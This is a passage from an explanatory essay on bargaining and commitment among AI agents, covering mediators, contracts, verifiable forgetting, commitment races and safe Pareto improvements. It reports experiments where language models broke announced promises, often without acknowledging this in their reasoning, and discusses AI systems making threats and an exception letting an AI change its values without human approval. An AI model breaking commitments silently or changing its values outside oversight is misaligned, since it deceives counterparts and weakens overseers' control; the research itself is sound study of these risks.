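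Players can also rely on a third party. A mediator could announce that it will hand over both caps if both players let it decide for them, and that if only one does, it will keep that player's cap. Letting the mediator decide is then safe for both Bill and Rose. Or they could sign a contract under which a player who keeps a cap while the other hands one over must pay that other player 1.5. Keeping a cap when the other player hands over would then earn 1.5 instead of 3, and handing over when the other keeps would earn 1.5 instead of 0, so handing over would be the best response to either choice.

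In the ten-day exchange, a contract covering only the last two days would be enough to make cooperation possible throughout. Suppose Bill and Rose bind themselves to hand over their caps on days 9 and 10 if both have done so on every earlier day. A player who keeps a cap on day 8 gains 1 that day but then loses 1 on each of the next two days. They can therefore cooperate on all ten days and get 20 each, although both know which day is the last.

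### Forgetting in a way that others can check

When having information harms a player, the player may prefer to get rid of it. A person can't prove that they have forgotten something, but Schlegel and Sun argue that an AI agent could. A trusted execution environment, a kind of secure hardware, runs a program in isolation from the rest of the computer and gives others cryptographic evidence of which program ran. If that program deletes what it has learned, others can rely on the deletion.

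They illustrate the benefit with a pricing example by Wei Dai. A shop offers the same customer an item on two days. The item is worth the same to the customer each day, and from the shop's point of view this value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the shop remembers the customer, there is an equilibrium that works as follows:

- On the first day, the shop charges 0.3.
- A customer who buys reveals a high value, so the shop charges 0.6 on the second day. A customer who doesn't buy can buy for 0.3 on the second day.
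- Only customers with a value of at least 0.6 buy on the first day. Those with values between 0.3 and 0.6 wait, even though the first price is below what the item is worth to them.

If the shop remembers the customer's first purchase, it earns 0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. If it verifiably forgets the customer overnight, nobody has a reason to wait, and the shop charges 0.5 each day and earns 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Remembering the first purchase therefore costs the shop 0.05. When the shop forgets, however, customers' average gain over the two days falls from 0.325 to 0.25.

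Forgetting can also protect a player from someone trying to build a reputation. In another of Schlegel and Sun's examples, a carpet seller and a buyer each pretend to be obstinate, as in Abreu and Gul's model. If the buyer visibly forgets how long they have been bargaining, the seller gains nothing by holding out, and there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives way. Sometimes one player's forgetting isn't enough. Suppose a gang kills shopkeepers who offer too little and wants future victims to hear about it. If only one shopkeeper forgets, the gang will still kill to impress the others, but if all of them forget together and the gang knows it, the killings no longer serve that purpose.

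Researchers have broken into this kind of secure hardware by measuring its timing and its patterns of memory use. The hardware also can't guarantee that no copy of the information exists elsewhere. In Osborne's game, deleting the state would do Column little good if it could look the state up again. Forgetting helps even less when the harm comes from computation, because the machine in the demand game could delete its prediction of the human and compute it again. Schlegel and Sun discuss programs that can run only once, which would help if the human could be sure the machine had no other way to simulate her.

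The right device therefore depends on why the player was losing:

| Source of the loss | Example | Device | Player's payoff without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others exploit its best responses | Demand game | A known policy of refusing some unfair claims | 1 → 5 |
| Others react to what it knows | Osborne's game, with ε at 0.1 | Proof that it doesn't know | 0.3 → 2 |
| Each player gains by defecting | Exchange of caps | Programs that read each other, a mediator or a contract | 1 → 2 |
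| Others can't trust it | Trust game | Letting others simulate it | 4 → 10 |

### Promises, mediators and contracts between language models

Language models often break promises that nothing enforces. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told each of nine models that it had publicly announced an action, told it what the other players had announced, and asked what it would actually do. Across six games with three to five players, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of cases. The rate ranged from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the models, when they broke a promise, usually didn't acknowledge in their reasoning that they were doing so.

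Some of these departures were harmless. If two people have announced that they will do a chore that needs only one, either can back out without hurting the group. Models broke their promises 73% of the time when they could gain without making the group worse off, and 38% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. The researchers assigned the announcements and instructed the models to maximize their own payout, so the experiment is better evidence that an announcement alone does little to constrain a model than that models would betray promises they had made themselves.

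*CoopEval* tested arrangements that give a model a reason to cooperate. Six models played four social dilemmas against each other: the prisoner's dilemma, the trust game, a three-player public goods game, and the traveler's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by slightly undercutting the other's price. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from full cooperation that they achieved, and the result after simulated selection in which higher-scoring models became more common.

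| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with records of their own and their earlier partners' games | 23% | – |
| New partners, with records of their own games only | 32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Repetition, a mediator and a contract can each in theory support full cooperation in all four games, though they also leave equilibria in which everyone defects. Contracts and mediators worked best in practice, even though the models had to design them. Each model proposed one, the players voted, and the winning proposal took effect, so one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. Weaker models lowered the average, especially with mediators, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B didn't reliably let the chosen mediator decide for them.

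The quality of the proposals varied by game. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate, and the rate was about 22% lower in the other two games. Contracts did best in the public goods game, where 94% of proposals made cooperation at least as good as any alternative whatever the other players did, compared with 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In the trust game, Claude's contracts succeeded 83% of the time and the other models' between 50% and 67%.

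*CoopEval* enforced every contract automatically, and each contract covered a single decision. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested agreements that two copies of a model had to follow over many moves. Its benchmark, CT-Bench, is a board game in which each player crosses a four-by-four grid of red and blue squares and uses up a chip of the matching color for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. A player scores only if it reaches the goal, earning 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over.

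Players could promise to pay for some of each other's later steps but didn't have to keep their promises. Without a contract, the six models broke 32% of them on average, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. In some games, the players could first negotiate a contract about particular squares, and a judge model turned it into code that made the payments automatically. These contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

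Whether a contract helped depended on its form. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 61% of games without a contract and in 79% with a contract in code. When the contract was in ordinary language and the judge decided at each move whether it applied, both finished in only 46%. The ordinary-language contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, and neither kind usually covered enough for both players to finish. But players with ordinary-language contracts proposed only half as many further deals, and when they rejected one, they nearly always cited the existing contract. A commitment can therefore lead to worse results than having none if a model misjudges it.

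On boards where one player could finish alone and the other needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and did not significantly change the stronger player's. About half of these contracts had each player cover the same number of squares, although the stronger player could have asked for much more. The players were mostly small or older models facing copies of themselves, usually once per board, so a more capable model facing a less capable one might demand more. In a separate version where players negotiated over points instead of squares, the agreements on these boards were often very unequal, and in 39% of cases only one player received anything from the other.

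## Races to commit, and making failed bargains less costly

A contract can help both sides, but a player can also commit to claiming more than the other side wants to give, and both sides may do this. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 points, and each locks in a claim of either 60 or 40. Each gets what they claimed unless both claim 60, which adds up to more than 100 and leaves them both with nothing. Ann's payoff comes first.

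| | Ben claims 40 | Ben claims 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann claims 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
| **Ann claims 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

If Ann learns in time that Ben has locked in 60, her best response is to claim 40. Each therefore wants to be the first to visibly lock in 60. If neither can see the other's claim in time, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each claims 60 with probability $p$. Claiming 40 always yields 40, and claiming 60 yields $60(1-p)$ on average. Setting these equal gives $p = 1/3$. Both claim 60 one time in nine, and each expects 40, compared with 50 from an even split.

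In a commitment race, each player gains by binding itself before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), a plan for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Verifying such a demand takes time, so both systems may lock one in before either learns of the other's demand.

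### Why agents might hurry

Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) makes the general argument about agents that weigh only the consequences of their actions, not how they came to face those consequences.

1. When such an agent learns of a commitment, it gives way if resisting would cost it more. It does this even if the other side bound itself only to exploit it.
2. It will also make demands and threats of its own whenever it expects others to give way.
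3. An agent that binds itself early can therefore control what later ones do, so each wants to commit before it learns about the others' commitments.
4. An agent that commits early has had less time to learn and think. Its commitment may be a bad one, and it may clash with another that somebody made in ignorance of it.

Kokotajlo calls these agents both "bullies" and "cowards". Concern for reputation can restrain them, because a child who hands over lunch money today can expect to lose it again tomorrow. But that concern may not be enough when a single encounter matters more than all the later ones.

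Agents that only want a fair deal can also clash. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that bind themselves to punish bullying but define it differently. One defines bullying as demanding more than you would get under the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain.

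These standards can recommend quite different divisions. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing 100 tons of fuel, and Ben can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each two-thirds of the most they could use, which is about 67 for Ann and 33 for Ben. If Ann insists on 67 and Ben insists on 50, their demands total 117 tons, and each thinks the other is demanding more than a fair share.

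### What it means to commit first

"First" here refers to what each agent has learned, not to when it acted. An agent moves first if the other's choice responds to its commitment and not the other way round. The machine in Slepnev's demand game could have been running for years before the human wrote down her number, but she still moved first because its answer depended on hers.

This can make thinking about the other side risky. If Ann works out that Ben will claim 60, her best response is to claim 40. If Ben expects her to work this out, he has a reason to claim 60. So she may want to commit herself before thinking much about him. Kokotajlo thinks the pressure to commit early is especially strong when others can follow an agent's reasoning, because the agent can't bluff.

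As a precaution, Ann could make her commitment conditional, claiming 60 unless Ben has already locked in 60, in which case she would claim 40. But DiGiovanni points out that the other side can exploit this. Suppose Ann thinks there is a probability $b$ that Ben has already locked in 60, and that otherwise he will read her commitment and give his best response. The conditional commitment gets her 40 either way, because if Ben is still free to choose, he will lock in 60 once he reads it. An unconditional claim of 60 gets her $60(1-b)$ on average, which is better if $b$ is below 1/3. If both of them reason this way and commit to 60 at the same time, both get nothing.

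### Would capable agents be so hasty?

People can see these clashes coming, but a very capable agent might still make the commitments that lead to them. Kokotajlo argues that the agent has a reason to commit before it has done all the thinking it would like to. He compares this to the centipede game, since all the agents would gain if everyone thought for longer, but each does better by committing a little sooner than the others.

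Kokotajlo gives several reasons to doubt another objection, that ruinous threats and fights will be rare among AI systems because they are fairly rare among people. An AI system can bind itself by changing its code, which makes extreme commitments easier to make and more believable. Some systems may be too powerful for their victims to retaliate against. AI systems may also care less about reputation if they don't expect to meet many other powerful agents. And people do sometimes make such threats and get into such fights, especially where no authority keeps order.

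A system that rushes into commitments might also fall for any other argument for acting before it is too late, and so be too foolish to do much harm. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but doesn't count on it. He holds the whole argument tentatively and doesn't claim that disastrous commitments are the likely outcome.

The argument depends most on its first step, that agents give way to any commitment they learn about. If everyone knew that Ann usually refused claims of 60, nobody would gain by hurrying to make one. The machine in the demand game could deter unfair claims by refusing some of them at random. But this deters only people who know about the refusals when they choose their claims, and agents in a commitment race choose before they learn how others will respond.

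### An easy solution, partly withdrawn

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence) disputes that there is any time pressure. The post argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes, provided that it commits before it looks at the other side's commitment and before its reasoning becomes too elaborate for anyone else to simulate.

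Two commitments made blindly can still clash, so the post proposes a rule that keeps small clashes cheap. Each side claims a share of a pie and destroys anything the other takes beyond what that claim left over. It then destroys a further half point for every point by which it falls short of its own claim. If both claim 51, each ends up with $x$, where

$$x = 49 - 0.5(51 - x),$$

which gives $x = 47$. Claims that overlap by 2 points therefore cost the pair 6 points. Two claims of 60 would leave each side with 20, which is a large loss but better than nothing.

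The extra half point discourages greed. Suppose Ann claims 51 and Ben claims 70. Without it, Ben would get 49, the most he could get from any claim compatible with Ann's. He would therefore lose nothing against Ann by claiming 70, and he would gain against anyone who claimed only 30. Under the full rule, he gets 28 and Ann gets 9.

A day after publishing the post, its author put the chance that the solution works at only 75%, because an agent might imagine the other side accurately enough to be influenced by it without meaning to. Three days later they described a possibly fatal flaw. Suppose Ann makes an exception for agents that locked in an extreme demand without knowing that she would give way to them. Giving way helps her when she meets such an agent, and it can't encourage anyone to become one, because the exception doesn't cover agents that knew about it. But if enough agents make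 this exception, those that lock in extreme demands without thinking will do well, and the race may return. The author still thinks the rule could stop a small overlap from turning into a disaster.

A commenter on the same post defends refusing even these agents, arguing that the refusal is aimed at whoever decided to create an agent that can't compromise, even though the agent can no longer change its mind. If people often disguised deliberate demands as thoughtless ones, others would learn to suspect and refuse both. The post's author thought this might be a better argument than their own. It still requires the people who decide to create such agents to anticipate the refusals, at least roughly.

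### Why being updateless may not help

An agent that uses policy selection sticks to a plan it chose in advance, so it needn't give way to commitments it learns about later. But Kokotajlo points out that it still has to decide how long to think first, because becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless, and later wrote that he was glad he hadn't been able to bind himself to anything.

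Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) gives two reasons why updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments. Their initial beliefs can trap them, and they are more likely to fail to coordinate. Suppose Ann and Ben are updateless, and each starts out thinking there is only a 20% chance that the other will claim 60. Each expects 0.8 × 60 = 48 from claiming 60, so each plans to claim it and to hold firm whatever happens. When they meet, both can see that they were wrong. But they still judge their plans by the original 20%, so neither gives way and both get nothing.

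If Ann updated her beliefs instead, she could give way and collect 40, but others would then have a reason to claim 60 from her. Learning about the other side protects her from clashes but makes her easier to exploit, and she can't fully avoid both problems.

Soto also responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that superintelligent agents will surely be clever enough to coordinate and avoid commitment races. Soto agrees that superintelligent agents will probably solve many problems that look impossible to us, but he doesn't think this guarantees coordination. Two extremely capable agents can still start with different beliefs or ideas of fairness. They could discover these differences by reasoning about each other, but a commitment race discourages that reasoning.

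*Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) suggests a compromise for agents that commit before they have thought of every relevant possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its initial beliefs to include it, then works out which plan those revised beliefs would have favored. This should make hasty plans less dangerous, but probably also less convincing, because an opponent might hope to change them by pointing out something the agent hadn't considered.

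### Making every commitment wait

A different proposal would slow the commitments down. Players would register them with a shared system, perhaps a blockchain or an international body, which would timestamp each one and treat it as tentative for a fixed period. Before the period ends, each player would submit a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. Players could make this decision depend on the decisions of those who registered before them, but not after.

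Suppose Ann registers a claim of 60. A second later Ben, who hasn't seen it yet, registers the same claim. Normally both would get nothing. But Ben learns during the waiting period that he was second, and he submits an instruction to drop to 40 if Ann keeps her claim. She keeps it, so she gets 60 and he gets 40. The waiting period also gives them time to notice less obvious conflicts between complicated commitments.

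The proposal makes a clash less likely, but Ann still gets 20 more than Ben for being a second faster. Ben might also refuse to back down, hoping to build a reputation for ruthlessness. And since nobody has to use the system, if players can bind themselves more quickly and just as convincingly somewhere else, they will race to do it there instead.

### Making a clash less costly

Another approach is to accept that some bargains will fail and make failure less destructive. A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents therefore don't need to agree on what would otherwise have happened, or on what would be fair.

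*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties that would normally fight over some territory. They could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each side, a war would do 30 worth of damage to each, and one side would win 60% of the time. On average, fighting gives the two sides 30 and 10, while the lottery gives them 60 and 40.

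The danger is that cheaper conflict may encourage more of it. Suppose Ann and Ben find a way to salvage something when both claim 60, so that each gets 10 instead of nothing. If they go on claiming 60 a third of the time, each expects 40 + 10/9, or about 41.1. But claiming 60 is now less risky. In the new equilibrium,

$$60(1-p) + 10p = 40,$$

so $p$ rises from 1/3 to 0.4. Both now claim 60 in 16% of cases instead of 11%, and each expects 40 again, so the gain has disappeared. If Ann also claims 60 more often from people outside the arrangement, the result is worse than before, because those clashes still pay nothing.

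Insurers face a similar problem when insured people take more risks. An SPI therefore has to make conflict less harmful without raising anyone's demands. Otherwise the other side has no reason to take part.

### Better payoffs with the same incentives

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, keep demands the same by changing all the payoffs in proportion. The players first bind themselves to act on the result of a substitute game, which they might play by writing their moves on slips of paper. In one example based on Chicken, each player's payoff in the substitute game is half the original payoff plus 2.5:

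| | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the substitute game |
|---|---|---|
| **Both go straight** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| **Only player 1 goes straight** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| **Only player 2 goes straight** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| **Both swerve** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Rescaling payoffs this way doesn't change anyone's best responses, so the players should make the same choices as before. No result is worse for either player, and most are better. The extra points come from a move that player 2 would never make alone, which gives 8 points to player 1 and none to player 2. When only player 1 goes straight, player 2 makes this move and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8 points. The players could easily avoid the −2 for a crash as well, but going straight would then be safer, so they might do it more often.

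This method fails in the 60/40 game. If a clash is to yield 10 points and a successful claim of 60 is still to yield 60, the payoff from claiming 40 has to rise to about 43.3 to keep the gaps between payoffs in proportion. But 60 and 43.3 add up to more than the 100 points available.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld have a clever solution for cases like this, which is to involve an outsider. Ann and Ben agree that they will always collect the full 100 points but keep only what their claims would have paid them. The rest goes to whoever holds a certificate, which they sell before they choose their claims. The certificate pays 100 if both claim 60, 20 if both claim 40, and nothing otherwise. With the original probabilities, it is worth

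$$\tfrac{1}{9} \times 100 + \tfrac{4}{9} \times 20 = 20.$$

If they sell it for 20 and split the money, each has 10 more points whatever happens, so their incentives don't change. Each now expects 50, as much as an even split would give them, although they never had to agree on one.

For this to work, Ann and Ben can't make other commitments before the sale, the buyer can't influence their claims, and Ann and Ben shouldn't learn the price until they have finished playing. The buyer is making an ordinary bet, and might offer much less than 20 for fear that Ann and Ben will secretly coordinate to make the certificate pay nothing.

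Sauerberg and Oesterheld also looked for SPIs in 50,000 random two-player games at each of seven sizes. SPIs that used a substitute game were considerably more common and more valuable when the players could pay each other. But payments also tended to give the players more to disagree about, because a game may have several SPIs that favor different sides. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify only afterwards, and shows that in some settings it is computationally hard even to tell whether an SPI exists.

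### Giving threats a different target

A surrogate goal is a kind of SPI for threats. An agent gets an extra goal that its owner doesn't care about, so that anyone who wants to threaten the agent can threaten that goal instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a blog post the following year.

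Ben's device burns both his crops and Ann's unless she pays him. Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 3 if she pays, and both get 0 if she refuses. If an AI agent decides for Ann and pays 80% of the time, her expected payoff is 0.8 and Ben's is 2.4.

Now Ann puts a straw figure in her field and makes the agent care about it as much as it cares about her crops. Ben can build a device that burns his own crops and the straw figure, but not Ann's crops. The agent still pays 80% of the time. If it refuses and the device goes off, Ann gets 3, because she loses only some straw. Suppose Ben gets 0.1 in that case, because he loses slightly less by setting off this device. Ann now expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 and Ben expects 2.42, so both are better off.

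Burning the straw figure must still leave Ben almost as badly off as carrying out the original threat would. If the agent gave in only 30% of the time, the original threat would earn Ben 0.9 on average, less than the 1 he gets by leaving Ann alone, so he wouldn't make it. If he could burn the figure and keep his own crops, he would expect 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6 and would start threatening her. DiGiovanni therefore compares threats that are almost equally bad for the threatener to carry out, and asks that the agent be just as likely to give in to either.

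Ben will switch targets only if he believes the agent would respond to the new threat as it would to the old one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) also stresses that the change has to be credible. One attraction of a surrogate goal is that Ben has no reason to resist it because, unlike a commitment never to pay, it doesn't harm him. It also doesn't matter who Ann, as the agent's owner, thinks has the stronger bargaining position. But a surrogate goal doesn't stop the blackmail, and Ann still pays as often as before.

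### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues construct SPIs from programs that can read each other's code, as in program equilibrium. Each program has a default way of bargaining and works roughly as follows:

- If the other program doesn't renegotiate, follow the default.
- If it does, check what would happen if both followed their defaults. If the result could be better for both, each program lists the improvements it would accept.
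- If the lists overlap, carry out an outcome that is on both. If they don't, follow the defaults.

In the 60/40 game, a natural fallback when both sides claim 60 is for each to get 40, the same as it would have got by giving way. If this doesn't change what the sides claim, each expects 40 + 40/9, or about 44.4. Even if the fallback led both to claim 60 every time, each would still get 40.

A fallback of 50 each would create a bad incentive, even though it might seem fairer. Suppose Ben would have claimed 40 because he knew that Ann was claiming 60. If he claimed 60 as well, he would get the fallback of 50 and gain 10 at her expense. A fallback of 40 removes this incentive because he gets 40 whether he gives way or not.

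DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to avoid programs with this kind of fallback. If both use them, each gets at least its lowest payoff among the outcomes that can't be improved for both sides, which is 40 in this game. The players needn't agree on a fair division or predict each other correctly, and because each can list several improvements, they needn't agree on one in advance. The method can't guarantee more than this minimum, so it prevents the worst results of a clash but doesn't ensure an even split.

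### What could still go wrong

The 2026 agenda identifies three assumptions behind this proof that need more work:

- **Independent commitments.** The players choose their programs without seeing or influencing each other's choices. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need this, but he wants to check it more carefully.
- **No punishment for taking part.** Each player believes that others won't bargain harder because it is willing to renegotiate. This could be wrong if others react to a crude signal, such as whether a player uses SPIs at all.
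- **Verifiable behavior.** Each player can check how the other's program would have responded to different programs. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the other side raised its demands because a fallback was available.

It is also unclear what counts as raising one's demands. "Participation independence" requires Ann's demands to be the same as if Ben hadn't taken part. "Foreknowledge independence" requires them to be the same as if she had known in advance that he wouldn't. Suppose Ann expects most people to take part, so she claims 60 from everyone with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3. Her demands don't depend on whether Ben takes part, so she satisfies participation independence. But she would have claimed 60 less often if she had known he wouldn't, so she violates foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni doesn't know whether players should insist on the stricter requirement.

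AI systems or their developers could also accidentally lose the option of using SPIs. For example, developers might forbid an AI system from changing its values without human approval. This seems sensible, but if a war between AI systems had killed everyone who could approve a change, the system couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible.

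Surrogate goals might work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first may expect future threats to target something it doesn't yet care about. It then has less reason to avoid a clash and may demand too much.

DiGiovanni writes that current models are "mostly poor" at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, even when given a lot of background material. This was an informal impression in April 2026, and newer models may well do better. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief first report on whether models are willing to make commitments that unwisely rule out SPIs, and a benchmark still in development, but says a lack of staff time is holding the work back. According to the agenda, perhaps only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts will produce clear failures, and it is uncertain how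 much those failures would reveal about future systems.

Critics doubt that any of this preparation is necessary. They argue that future AI systems capable enough to make dangerous commitments should also be able to discover SPIs, or something better, without help. Some expect agents with a good decision theory to solve the problem by refusing unfair demands in the right way. DiGiovanni agrees that advanced systems will probably use SPIs by default, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify making that outcome more likely.

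His best argument is that an early system, or the people in charge of it, might make a binding commitment before anyone has thought carefully about the alternatives, and a more capable successor might be unable to undo it. That is a good reason to avoid irreversible commitments for as long as possible, even if the critics are right about what later systems will be able to work out. But if others know that an agent is waiting, they have a reason to lock in a claim of 60 first.
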